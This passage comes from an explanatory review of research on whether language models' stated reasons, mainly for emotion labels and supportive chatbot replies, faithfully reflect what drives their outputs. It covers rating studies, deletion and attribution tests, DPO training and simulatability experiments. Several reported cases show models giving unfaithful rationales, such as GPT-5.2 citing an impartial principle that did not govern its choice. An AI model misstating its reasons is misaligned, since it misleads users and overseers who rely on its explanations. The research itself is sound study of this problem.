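Written as a formula, with *A*ₖ for the score of the group for criterion *k*, this is

score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ max *A*ₖ

where the maximum is over the criteria to which claim *i* belongs.

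Suppose a model labels the message about the dog "grief" and makes three claims: the user mentions a death, the tone is unpleasant, and the user grew up with the dog. The first might score 1 and the second 0.5. The third scores 0 because the user never said so, and the average is 0.5. Now suppose the model adds that it tends to choose "grief" whenever it sees the word "died", whatever else the message contains. Even if this claim about the model is true, nothing in the message supports it, so it would probably score 0 and lower the average to 0.375.

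When the six models were simply asked for an explanation, their explanations scored between 0.87 and 0.92 on this task, but their labels matched the dataset's only 27% to 41% of the time. GPT-5-mini got the most labels right and had the lowest explanation score.

Some of the "wrong" labels may have been reasonable, because the list separates anger from annoyance and sadness from grief, and only one answer counts as right for each comment. Even so, an explanation can evidently cite all the right cues and accompany a label that the human annotators didn't choose. Across the seven tasks, Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent association between a model's accuracy and the score of its explanations. Their test had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only about a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so a weak link may exist.

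Asking the models to think step by step made little difference to their scores on emotion. Asking them to question themselves and describe the process lowered the scores. GPT-5.2-Pro's fell from 0.91 to 0.73, though the accuracy of its labels hardly changed, from 32% to 30%. Its score probably fell because questions and doubts don't count as evidence from the comment. If the model really was unsure, an explanation that admitted it would be more truthful but score lower.

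The results also depend on which model is the judge. When Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite replaced GPT-5-mini, the emotion scores fell to between 0.73 and 0.81, and GPT-5.2-Pro went from second place to last, though Claude Opus 4.5 stayed in the top two. The researchers describe the rankings as largely consistent across judges, which seems generous for the emotion task.

The psychologists who reviewed the scoring mostly agreed with it when commenters expressed emotion openly, through emojis, thanks or praise, but thought the judge was too lenient when the wording was neutral or ambiguous. The judge tended to treat any positive cue as strong emotion and rarely gave partial credit for subtle or mixed emotions such as relief. The scores are probably least reliable for mixed feelings, which matter most here because people who write to an emotional chatbot often have them.

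### Separating the appraisal from the emotion

T-FIX compares models with labels chosen by readers of the comments. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) instead asked the people who had the emotions. A thousand participants in Britain and the United States described a recent emotional event, and GPT-4o assembled their answers into a short story for them to correct. They explained in their own words how much the event had mattered to them, whether it went as expected, how it helped or hurt them, whether they felt in control and who was responsible. They then rated 22 more specific appraisals and reported their emotions. For half of the stories, five other people read the story and answered the same questions as they thought the writer would.

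This gives separate data for each stage in appraisal theory: the situation, the reasoning about it, the appraisal ratings and the emotion. A model that correctly predicts "angry" can still get the appraisal wrong, for example by rating the wrong person as responsible.

Sun and colleagues gave six models the stories and tested each stage separately. Two evaluators judged the models' reasoning on 100 of the stories by comparing it with what the writer had said. The emotion columns give F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model finds the emotions the writer reported without adding others.

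| Who answered | Reasoning consistent with the writer's | Error in appraisal ratings (lower is better) | Positive emotions (F1) | Negative emotions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 45% | 0.389 | 0.615 | 0.564 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 0.357 | 0.490 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 0.365 | 0.556 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 48% | 0.430 | 0.513 | 0.617 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 50% | 0.395 | 0.450 | 0.601 |
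| PsyLLM | 48% | 0.349 | 0.441 | 0.593 |
| EmoLLaMA | 50% | 0.443 | 0.224 | 0.532 |

Claude and GPT-5.2 did best overall and beat the human readers on most of these measures. All the models were worse than the readers at positive emotions, often missing hope, gratitude and inspiration. Newer models may do better. The researchers had switched off the models' thinking modes after a pilot found no significant gain from them.

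PsyLLM, trained on synthetic counselling dialogues, predicted appraisal ratings best but had no such advantage in naming emotions. EmoLLaMA, trained on emotion analysis data, came first on every overlap measure for its reasoning, including BLEU. But it was the worst at predicting what people felt, and it came last on all the remaining measures except consistency, where it tied for third.

Higher consistency doesn't quite mean that the models understood the writers better than other people did. When evaluators had to choose the single best answer, they chose the human readers' answers about as often as Claude's, 15% of the time each. The models' answers were longer and covered more possibilities, so evaluators had more to agree with.

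They also embellished what the writers had said. One writer said he hadn't felt in control when his basketball team lost because he was just watching from home. In Claude's version, the game had left him "completely powerless and frustrated". In a story closer to the case of the grieving user, a friend had to have her dog put to sleep, and the writer thought nobody was to blame because the dog was 14. A human reader put this as "It's just life". The evaluators preferred Claude's answer, which spoke of heartbreak, nature taking its course and deep sadness.

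### Does reasoning improve the prediction?

Sun and colleagues then added reasoning to the story before asking each model for its predictions. When they added the writer's own reasoning, all six models predicted the appraisal ratings more accurately. Emotion labels improved less consistently. Models found more of the emotions that writers had reported but also inferred ones they had not, and the average F1 per story barely changed, but the scores rose noticeably for most models when the researchers pooled the results across stories.

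Model-written reasoning mostly made predictions worse. The error in appraisal ratings rose for four models, stayed about the same for EmoLLaMA and fell only for Llama. F1 for negative emotions fell for all six models, and GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, about 0.10. The researchers suspect the cause is the reasoning's exaggerated emotional language, which could lead a model to predict stronger or additional feelings in the next step.

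The contrast isn't surprising, because the writer's reasoning includes facts missing from the story, such as the dog's age. A model is given only the story, so it can only interpret it or invent details. This suggests that an emotional chatbot would gain more from asking the user what the event meant to them than from speculating about it at length. However, CAREBench tested models on single stories, and none of them could ask a question.

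In another experiment, the researchers replaced the writer's reasoning in the prompt with a reader's, using cases where the two had rated an appraisal on opposite sides of the midpoint. The appraisal ratings of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen tended to shift in the same direction as the human ratings, while EmoLLaMA's ratings barely changed. Llama and PsyLLM were reasonably good at naming negative emotions but responded less to the swap than the three stronger models. A correct emotion label is therefore poor evidence that a model derived it from an appraisal.

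### When raters disagree

The two evaluators of the models' reasoning often disagreed. They gave the same verdict on consistency 62.5% of the time, an agreement score of only 0.25 after correcting for chance. They agreed on the best answer 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Small differences between the models' scores on these measures therefore mean very little.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Sun and colleagues tried to keep careless participants out of their dataset by inserting attention checks, looking for pasted text and implausible typing speeds, and dropping people who finished suspiciously fast. These checks remove people who aren't reading, but careful readers can also disagree.

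The pattern of disagreement helps to distinguish random clicking from real ambiguity. Someone who clicks at random will disagree with others about easy cases as often as about hard ones, and will probably contradict themselves if they see the same case again. Real ambiguity should cause disagreement mainly on particular questions. The evaluators agreed most about who was responsible for an event and least about how it had helped or hurt the writer, which is a more personal matter. Readers also differed from writers in consistent directions, which random clicking wouldn't produce. They tended to overestimate how urgent a situation was and attributed loneliness, panic, guilt and confusion more often than the writers reported them.

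If the ambiguity is real, averaging the ratings loses information. Five readers might split three to two over whether the user whose dog died is mainly sad or mainly angry, and a rationale that says "possibly both" would be the most accurate. Using a language model as the rater can hide the ambiguity entirely, because it returns a single confident answer. Running it repeatedly doesn't fix this. When Sun and colleagues sampled four open models many times, the models were close to chance at identifying the appraisals on which people disagreed most.

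When a disagreement is about what the user felt or how they saw an event, the user is best placed to settle it. They may misremember or change their mind, but agreement among five strangers isn't enough to overrule them. Two of the three main studies here never asked the person concerned. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their appraisals are those of readers, and the Reddit users in T-FIX had no say in the labels.

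A clinician is better placed to judge whether a feeling is a good reason for a particular kind of support, or whether the rationale overlooks a sign of danger. A user may love a reply that reassures them about something they should worry about. Clinicians also differ among themselves. Havaldar and colleagues' experts agreed with each other, but they designed their scoring so that anyone using it can replace the criteria to suit a given expert. An outside annotator can check whether the message supports the rationale's claims and whether an ordinary reader can follow the rationale.

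### Why good ratings don't establish faithfulness

Ratings from suitable judges can establish that a rationale is accurate, clear and plausible. This is worth knowing because a chatbot that regularly misreads its users has a serious problem, whether or not its rationales are faithful.

A rater sees only the user's message, the chatbot's reply and the stated rationale. All three can be identical for a chatbot that held back advice because of the user's loss and one that was following its developer's rule. Any rating based only on these texts must then be the same for both, whether it comes from a word count, a crowdworker, a panel of psychologists or a much better language model. More raters would make the score more precise without changing this. A low rating also doesn't prove that a rationale is unfaithful, since the rationale can faithfully report the chatbot's misreading of the message.

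## Tests that compare the words a model cites with the words that drive its emotion label

If two chatbots write the same reply for different reasons, a rater can't tell them apart, but an experimenter sometimes can by changing the user's message. In the simplest experiments of this kind, a model labels the emotion or sentiment of a text and cites the words that it says decided the label. Researchers then check whether the label depended on those words. The model doesn't write a supportive reply, so these experiments cover only one of an emotional chatbot's decisions, identifying what the user feels.

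Researchers test a model's behaviour because they have no ground-truth explanations to compare the model's explanations with. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes this problem and adds that outsiders can hardly examine the internals of large proprietary models.

### Deleting the cited words, or everything else

Suppose a model gives text *x* the label *ŷ* and cites the words *r*. Two scores describe how much the label depends on them:

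comprehensiveness = P(*ŷ* | *x*) − P(*ŷ* | *x* without *r*)

sufficiency = P(*ŷ* | *x*) − P(*ŷ* | *r* alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the label's probability falls when the researcher removes the cited words, and sufficiency is how much it falls when the researcher keeps only those words. Good citations have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

Suppose a model reads "My dog died this morning and my boss still wants a report by five" and gives "sadness" a probability of 0.90. Here are invented results for two possible citations:

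| Cited words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, died | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| boss, report | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The model relied on "dog" and "died", so a rationale that cited "boss" and "report" would be unfaithful. The scores can also conflict. If the user had added "I can't stop crying", the model might still give sadness 0.88 without "dog" and "died". Comprehensiveness would then be close to zero, even though those two words alone would still be enough for the label.

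Researchers have to limit how many words a model may cite, because a model that cited the whole message would get a perfect sufficiency score of zero without explaining anything. They should also run the test in a new session, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) stresses, because otherwise the model can repeat its earlier answer. A cruder version ignores probabilities and counts how often the label changes.

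### Six emotions in Persian

Mehrazar, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Explain Themselves in Low-Resource Languages?*, ran these tests on 300 Persian texts, about 50 each for sadness, happiness, anger, surprise, hatred and fear. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, which are now older models that newer ones outperform. Each model chose an emotion for the text and listed five words as the most influential. It gave the emotion first in one condition and the words first in the other.

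The researchers took the probabilities from the models' output data instead of asking the models how sure they were. The models were overconfident, so the researchers corrected the probabilities with a method called temperature scaling. It divides the model's raw score *z* for each label by a constant *T* before converting the scores to probabilities:

P(label *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

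A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which label comes first. The researchers fitted *T* on 210 other texts, separately for each model and condition. These are the corrected results:

| Model and order | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Label changed without the words | Label changed with only the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, label first | 0.27 | 0.08 | 38% | 22% |
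| GPT-4o, words first | 0.23 | 0.25 | 32% | 36% |
| GPT-4-turbo, label first | 0.18 | −0.02 | 53% | 24% |
| GPT-4-turbo, words first | 0.24 | 0.25 | 43% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3, label first | 0.08 | 0.08 | 30% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3, words first | 0.12 | 0.19 | 27% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3, label first | 0.19 | 0.13 | 40% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3, words first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 48% | 30% |

The five words the model called most influential were usually enough on their own to reproduce its label. In seven of the eight rows, though, the model also usually kept its label after those words were deleted. This may not count against the citations, because many of the texts probably expressed the emotion more than once, like the message that mentions crying. The researchers don't report what happens when they delete five random words, so it's hard to say how much better than chance the citations were.

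Mehrazar and colleagues conclude that most of the models' explanations were more faithful when the label came first, with DeepSeek-V3 as the exception. This would be surprising, since words listed after the label cannot have influenced it. But the evidence is mixed, because sufficiency scores were better with the label first for all four models, while comprehensiveness scores were better with the words first for three of them.

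Before the correction, comprehensiveness also favoured label first for three of the four models. The correction lowered GPT-4-turbo's label-first score from 0.47 to 0.18, because it reduced the model's average confidence by 39 percentage points on the full texts but by only about 10 on the texts with words missing. The rates at which labels changed, which the correction doesn't affect, mostly favour label first. So the conclusion has some support, but it depends a good deal on the choice of score.

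Asking for the words first may also have changed the decision, a risk that *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises for self-explanations in general. All four models' labels were two to four percentage points less accurate in this condition.

### What agreement with people measures

According to its abstract, the Persian study evaluates faithfulness by comparing the models' influential words with those that human annotators picked. Twenty-five native speakers, all computing undergraduates, labelled texts and chose five words for each. The researchers then counted how many words each model shared with the people and with the other models, using only texts that both had labelled the same way.

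One measure is the fraction of the five words that two lists share. Another divides the number of shared words by the number of different words across both lists. If a model and a person share three words, the scores are 3/5, or 0.6, and 3/7, or about 0.43. The models shared more than half their words with one another but fewer with people. People tended to choose insults, slang and other emotional expressions. For one angry message, GPT-4-turbo instead cited words such as "your mom" and "well-read".

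This comparison measures plausibility, since the annotators could report only what had influenced them. If GPT-4-turbo called the message angry because of "your mom", citing those words was faithful, however odd it seemed to the annotators. Low agreement might still worry a developer because it suggests that the models overlook colloquial cues. The study's evidence about faithfulness comes from its deletion tests.

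The researchers also ran the deletion tests on people. The label changed 53% of the time when the chosen words were removed and 39% of the time when only those words remained. The researchers took the 53% as a sign that people rely heavily on the words they choose. But different people labelled the original and altered versions of each text, and they would often have disagreed without any deletions, since people matched the dataset's label only 66% of the time even on complete texts. The human figures therefore can't serve as a benchmark for the models.

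### Checking citations against the model's own calculations

Another check compares the cited words with the scores that an attribution method gives each input word. Such a method computes the scores from the model's internal calculations, without asking the model for an explanation. Gradient-times-input, for example, measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation and multiplies the result by that representation. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output's score and divides it among the model's parts, layer by layer, back to the input words.

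In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested three open models of two to eight billion parameters, using three attribution methods. The models classified 200 food recalls by hazard, such as allergens or bacteria, and 200 movie-review snippets as positive or negative. After each label, the researchers asked the model for the most important phrases.

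On the food recalls, the phrases the models cited correlated with the words experts had marked and with the gradient-times-input scores. On the reviews, the phrases correlated with human choices to varying degrees, but not with any of the attribution methods. The review task is closer to emotion recognition because a reviewer's opinion is often spread across several sentences, while a recall usually names its hazard in a word or two.

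The researchers also hid words in order of importance, a fifth of the text at a time, and watched for a change of label. The cited phrases did about as well on this test as the attribution methods. Words people had marked also did well, although these people weren't trying to describe how any model worked. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that reports on its own process from one that picks the words anyone would pick.

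Randl and colleagues favour the second explanation, that cited words seem faithful because they mimic human judgement. Their paper *Mind the Gap* (2025) repeats this conclusion for models of up to 70 billion parameters and describes cited words as the model's "guess" at an explanation based on its training data.

Such a guess will often be right, because models trained on human text tend to respond to the words that people respond to. It is most likely to be wrong when the model relies on something a sensible person would ignore. Suppose a chatbot had learned to apply the label "anger" to every message that mentions a boss. If one of those messages also contained an insult, the chatbot would probably cite the insult as its reason.

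### Why researchers reach different verdicts

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked four open models to cite words that justified their decisions about sentiment, signs of forced labour and claims about climate. They measured plausibility by how well the cited words agreed with those chosen by human annotators. To measure faithfulness, they hid the cited words and compared the effect with that of hiding words chosen by two attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient-times-input. The words the models cited included some that mattered to their decisions, while the attribution methods tended to select structural parts of the text.

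Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers turned a list of words into a test. A list such as "dog", "died" and "morning" doesn't show which word matters most to the model. Brandl and Eberle tested the cited words and first hid those whose removal had the largest effect. Hiding them in random order had a weaker effect. Randl and colleagues gave all cited words equal importance and broke ties at random. Brandl and Eberle's procedure shows whether the cited words include influential ones, but the experimenter, not the model, identifies them.

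The researchers also differ in what they expect of an explanation. Randl and colleagues ask whether the cited words fully and accurately describe the decision, and treat weak correlation with attribution scores as evidence that the words don't. But attribution methods often give high scores to punctuation and other structural elements, which a model needs to process a sentence. People wouldn't normally mention these when explaining why a review is negative. A mismatch may therefore mean only that the two kinds of explanation describe different things.

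Brandl and Eberle tested only correct predictions, where the model is more likely to have used the words that people find relevant. Their result is therefore less informative about a chatbot that has misread its user.

The studies' findings agree more than their conclusions do. Cited words usually matter to some extent, but they aren't reliably the words that matter most. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tested this by asking models to name their top three factors from a fixed list of input features. It then measured the effect of removing each feature, and of keeping that feature while removing the other changeable information. The models' rankings partly agreed with the measured effects, to a degree that varied between models and tasks, but the three cited features weren't reliably the three strongest by either test.

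### Comparing the causes of an answer with the causes of its explanation

Free-text explanations are harder to test in this way because they may not cite any particular words. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies attribution methods to the explanation as well as the answer. For the paper's Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, two Llama models answered multiple-choice questions about common sense and school science, then explained each answer five times. The bank contains more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations.

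For each answer, the researchers scored how much every word of the question had contributed to the probability of the answer. They did the same for each explanation, and checked whether the two sets of scores ranked the words in a similar order. For *m* words, with *d*ᵢ as the difference between word *i*'s two ranks, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

The rank correlation ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose the answer "sadness" depended most on "dog", then on "died", "boss" and "report". If the explanation depended on them in the order "dog", "report", "boss", "died", the differences in rank would be 0, 2, 0 and 2, and ρ would be 1 − 48/60, or 0.2.

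The actual average correlations were about that low with LIME and higher with layer integrated gradients. LIME, which hides random sets of words in hundreds of copies of the text and fits a simple formula to the effects, gave averages between 0.11 and 0.22, depending on the model and dataset. Layer integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave 0.39 to 0.46. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation may be noise, since two LIME estimates for the same answer wouldn't match perfectly either.

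Explanations of the same answer also differed a lot, and a user who asks a chatbot for its reason sees only one. For the larger model on the common-sense questions, the average LIME score was 0.05 for the worst of five explanations and 0.32 for the best. In one example, a model chose "windy" in a question about sails. Its best explanation was about wind filling the sails, and its worst was about calm seas.

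Explanations for correct answers were not noticeably more consistent than explanations for wrong ones. Consistency is also weaker than faithfulness, because an explanation can depend on "dog" and "died", as the answer did, and still misstate how the model used them.

### Training models to close the gap

Admoni and colleagues then trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. For each question, they paired the explanation that had the highest correlation, *e*⁺, with the one that had the lowest, *e*⁻. DPO minimizes

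−log σ(β [log (π(*e*⁺)/π₀(*e*⁺)) − log (π(*e*⁻)/π₀(*e*⁻))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β controls how closely the new model stays to the original, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better explanation over the worse one more than it used to.

The gap narrowed slightly. When the trained model gave both the answer and the explanation, average correlations rose by 0.01 to 0.05, and accuracy barely changed. For the larger model on the common-sense questions, LIME's average rose from 0.18 to 0.21. The percentages in the paper can make the gains look larger. On one set of science questions, the researchers report a 92.6% gain in the average for the worst explanations, but that average only rose from −0.02 to 0.02. A smaller check on a Qwen model found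 almost no improvement, and the median score fell slightly.

The larger model did worse when the researchers fine-tuned it only on the preferred explanations, without the rejected ones. Its average fell from 0.18 to 0.11. The same could happen to emotional support systems, because their developers mostly train them to imitate selected reasons. But those systems write their reasons before the reply, so the training might affect them differently.

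The improvements carried over to other sets of questions, but not to other attribution methods. A model trained to score as consistent under integrated gradients scored about the same as before under LIME. The two methods also ranked explanations differently. Their top choices out of five matched only about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would, on average, agree about this much, though the researchers call the agreement moderate.

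Admoni and colleagues argue that the training didn't just exploit the quirks of one method, because a second similarity measure, which they hadn't trained on, also improved. But they calculated that measure from the same attribution scores, so it would probably have improved even if the training had exploited those quirks. Until attribution methods agree more closely, a developer who advertises "more faithful" explanations on this basis should say which method they used.

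Human readers didn't notice any of this. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of 80 explanations at 2.92 out of 3 before training and 2.88 after it.

### What deletion does to a text

Deleting words can change a label for reasons unrelated to the words' meaning. In one of the Persian texts, the writer longs to be so engrossed in great books that the sight of snow makes their mood many times better. GPT-4o labelled the text happiness and cited words meaning "good", "engaged" and "enthusiasm", among others. With those words removed, the text read that the writer's mood "gets many times [removed]", and the model changed its label to sadness. It may have depended on the missing words, or it may have treated the gaps as standing for something bad. Its instructions said that influential words were missing and that it should consider the gaps as part of the context.

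Models also give default answers when a text contains too little information. In Randl and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model labelled every food recall "biological" when all the words were hidden. It had already given about 30% of the recalls this label, so hiding all their words couldn't change it, however good the citations were.

Keeping only the cited words causes a similar problem, because a model that sees only "dog" and "died" may fill in the rest of the message. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) therefore tests whether the cited words are sufficient for the label under the model's own beliefs about the input.

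*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that the same model can give different outputs for an identical input. Researchers can partly control for this by running the unaltered text several times and by deleting the same number of random words. If the label changes nearly as often in these controls as when they delete the cited words, the test provides little evidence about whether those words drive the label.

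### From an emotion label to a supportive reply

These tests suit emotion labels because the model picks from a short list and each option has a probability. Admoni and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions for the same reason, and expect open-ended tasks to be much harder. A supportive reply can take many acceptable forms, so a change in its wording may not mean the chatbot has made a different decision.

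An experimenter could treat the support strategy as the label, delete "dog" and "died", and measure how the probability of "reflection of feelings" changes. This would reasonably test the claim that the chatbot acknowledged grief because of the death. But the stated reason also covers the chatbot's decision not to give advice, which might come from a developer's rule against advice in first replies. If so, deleting the two words would remove the condolences, but the chatbot would still give no advice. A single score for the whole reply would change a lot and seem to confirm both parts of the reason, so the experimenter would have to score the two decisions separately.

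Some reasons also don't correspond to specific words that an experimenter could delete. A chatbot might say that it held back advice because the user hadn't asked for any, or because the user seemed to blame themselves, though the message never mentioned blame. In a long conversation, the user may have mentioned the dog ten times, so removing one mention would prove little. To test reasons like these, an experimenter has to rewrite the situation and see whether the reply changes.

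## Tests that change the situation or the reasoning and watch the reply

A stated reason usually implies how the chatbot would reply in other situations. If it held back advice because the user had just lost a dog, it should be more willing to advise a user who has lost nothing. An experimenter can check this by rewriting the user's message and reading the new reply. Other experiments add something to the message that might sway the chatbot, or alter its chain of thought. All these methods can test free-text reasons. But nearly all the published experiments use questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, so their results apply only partly to supportive conversation.

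### Three experiments on one reply

The simplest experiment changes the fact cited in the rationale. Suppose the message now reads "My printer died this morning and my boss still wants a report by five." If the chatbot suggests sending the report by email, the change affected whether it gave advice. If it only replies that this must be frustrating, its stated reason for withholding advice is probably wrong. The developer's rule imagined earlier would produce this second reply.

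The edit keeps the word "died" because a chatbot that reacts to the word rather than the loss might offer condolences for the printer. The opposite edit, "I had to say goodbye to my dog this morning", removes the word but keeps the loss, so the reply should stay much the same.

A single edit is not conclusive, whether or not the reply changes. If the chatbot offers advice once the loss is replaced with a dead printer, it may do so because a printer can be fixed, not because nobody is grieving. If the reply doesn't change, the chatbot may have had two reasons, each of which was enough. For example, it might avoid advice after a loss and also avoid it until it has asked a question. The loss would then be a real reason, but removing it would make no difference. The experimenter therefore needs several edits and many replies to each version.

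Another experiment adds an influence and checks whether the rationale mentions it. Suppose the user adds, "My sister says anyone who really cared would tell me what to do." The chatbot now suggests asking for an extension, and explains that the deadline is only hours away. If it usually gives advice when the remark is included and rarely when it isn't, the remark influenced the reply and the rationale left it out. This proves that the rationale is incomplete, but the deadline may also have influenced the reply. Mentioning the sister wouldn't prove that the rationale is faithful, since the chatbot might mention her even when her opinion made no difference. And if the remark doesn't change the reply, the experiment can't show whether the chatbot would have disclosed an influence.

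The experimenter can also keep the user's message the same and edit the chain of thought. In the chain imagined earlier, the model wrote that talking about the deadline would feel cold. The experimenter changes this to "the deadline is what worries the user most" and has the model continue from there. If the model now gives advice, its reply depends on the chain, which ablation by retraining couldn't establish. But the model may have decided to offer condolences before it wrote the original chain, in which case the chain affected the reply but doesn't explain how the model reached that decision.

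If the reply stays the same after the chain of thought is edited, the model may have ignored the chain, or it may have reread the user's message and corrected an obvious mistake. Deleting the whole chain avoids contradicting the message but puts the model in a situation it rarely encounters. Researchers can run this experiment only on models whose raw reasoning they can access, and they can't run it on an explanation written after the reply.

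### Predicting a model's decisions from its explanations

Changing the fact a chatbot cites tests one reason at a time. To score many explanations together, researchers measure simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read the model's explanation can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this kind of test on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a yes-or-no question and explained its answer, in random order. In one task, it judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers then found another patient in the same dataset who differed in one or two features, such as age. Five "predictor" models guessed what the tested model would conclude about the second patient, once knowing only its answer about the first and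 once after also reading its explanation. The researchers compared the guesses with the tested model's actual answers on 7,000 such pairs.

If *A* is the share of correct guesses, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = (*A*with − *A*without) / (1 − *A*without)

The numerator is the improvement from reading the explanations, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. For Claude Opus 4.5, the predictors were right 74.00% of the time without explanations and 81.38% of the time with them. That is an improvement of 7.38 points out of a possible 26.00, so the NSG is about 28%. The explanations of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, gave a slightly larger improvement of 7.44 points, but its baseline of 69.25% left more room to improve, so its NSG is only 24%. A negative score means that the explanations made the predictions worse.

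All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. Gemma 3 4B, another small open model, scored highest, and beyond a modest size, bigger models weren't clearly better. A perfect score wasn't attainable, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. An observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 78%, compared with 36% for its explanations.

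The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors improved by about 5 percentage points and the three weaker ones by 11 or 12. Without explanations, all five too often predicted that the tested model would change its answer when it didn't, and the explanations reduced this error. Some of the gain may therefore come from the predictors simply predicting fewer changes.

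### Whether a model explains itself better than an outsider can

Any sensible explanation might help observers predict the chatbot's replies, whoever wrote it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* raises a related worry that human observers may predict a model's behaviour from their own knowledge of the world and not from its explanation. Comparing guesses made with and without explanations removes some of this problem, but an explanation could still prompt observers to use what they already know.

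Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families. For the GPT-5 models, the average NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. The difference was smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0% and 33.2%. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

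The advantage is consistent but small. In every family, explanations from outsiders, models that had seen only the question and the answer, provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. An outsider could probably have given the reason in the dog example too, since nearly any chatbot would explain a condolence by pointing to the loss. An observer would learn something about this particular chatbot only from a reason that an outsider wouldn't have guessed.

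Some explanations mislead even when the average score is good. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. This definition doesn't require that anyone guessed right beforehand, so the explanation didn't necessarily cause the errors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men, so the impartial-sounding principle it had cited didn't govern its decision.

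None of the study's seven datasets concerns emotional support. Three are about health (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer), three are about employees leaving, incomes and bank marketing, and the last contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The dilemmas are probably the closest to supportive conversation, because they involve values and have no agreed answer. They also had the lowest average NSG, 6% compared with 43% for diabetes, and all the Gemma models scored below zero on them. An emotional chatbot's reasons could easily be less informative than the headline results suggest. The researchers say that extending the measure to free-text replies is still an open problem.

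### Asking a model what would have changed its decision

Researchers can ask the model itself what it would do in a different situation, rather than have observers infer it. The chatbot might answer, "If your printer had broken instead, I would have suggested something practical," which is a self-generated counterfactual. The counterfactual is valid if the altered message changes the decision in a new session, and minimal if no smaller change would have done so.

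Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that models struggle to meet both conditions. Their seven models, now superseded, made predictions about incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of features, so they knew exactly where its decisions changed. For an input *z*, the model's proposed counterfactual *z*′ and the nearest input *z** that would really change the decision, they calculated

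excess distance = *d*(*z*, *z*′) − *d*(*z*, *z**)

where *d* is scaled so that the two most different inputs are 1 apart.

When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 produced a valid one every time, but overshot by 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When asked to alter a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. This is a bit like the chatbot saying that it would have given advice if the user had been perfectly happy, which is true but not informative.

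When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes that were too small. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the models and datasets, only 15% of the proposals were exactly minimal. Inconsistent predictions don't explain the failures, because when the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for one model, 91% of its invalid proposals stayed invalid under every wording.

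Other studies had more mixed results. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, reported that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactual reasoning. But Randl and colleagues found that the two larger of their three models could rewrite a movie review so that their own label for it changed in at least 94% of cases. That is encouraging for emotion labels, but a model can make a bad review good just by knowing what good reviews look like.

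*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often produced edits that changed their own decisions. Guiding the models with rationales in the prompt made their edits smaller and closer to human choices, but those edits changed the decision less often. A developer who prompted a chatbot this way and judged its explanations by eye would think they had become more faithful.

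These results are compatible with the positive simulatability scores. A model can correctly report that age affects its prediction but fail to identify the age at which the prediction would change. Similarly, the chatbot might correctly report that the loss affected its reply but be unable to predict whether a smaller loss, such as the death of a goldfish, would have led to the same reply.

### Influences that models leave out

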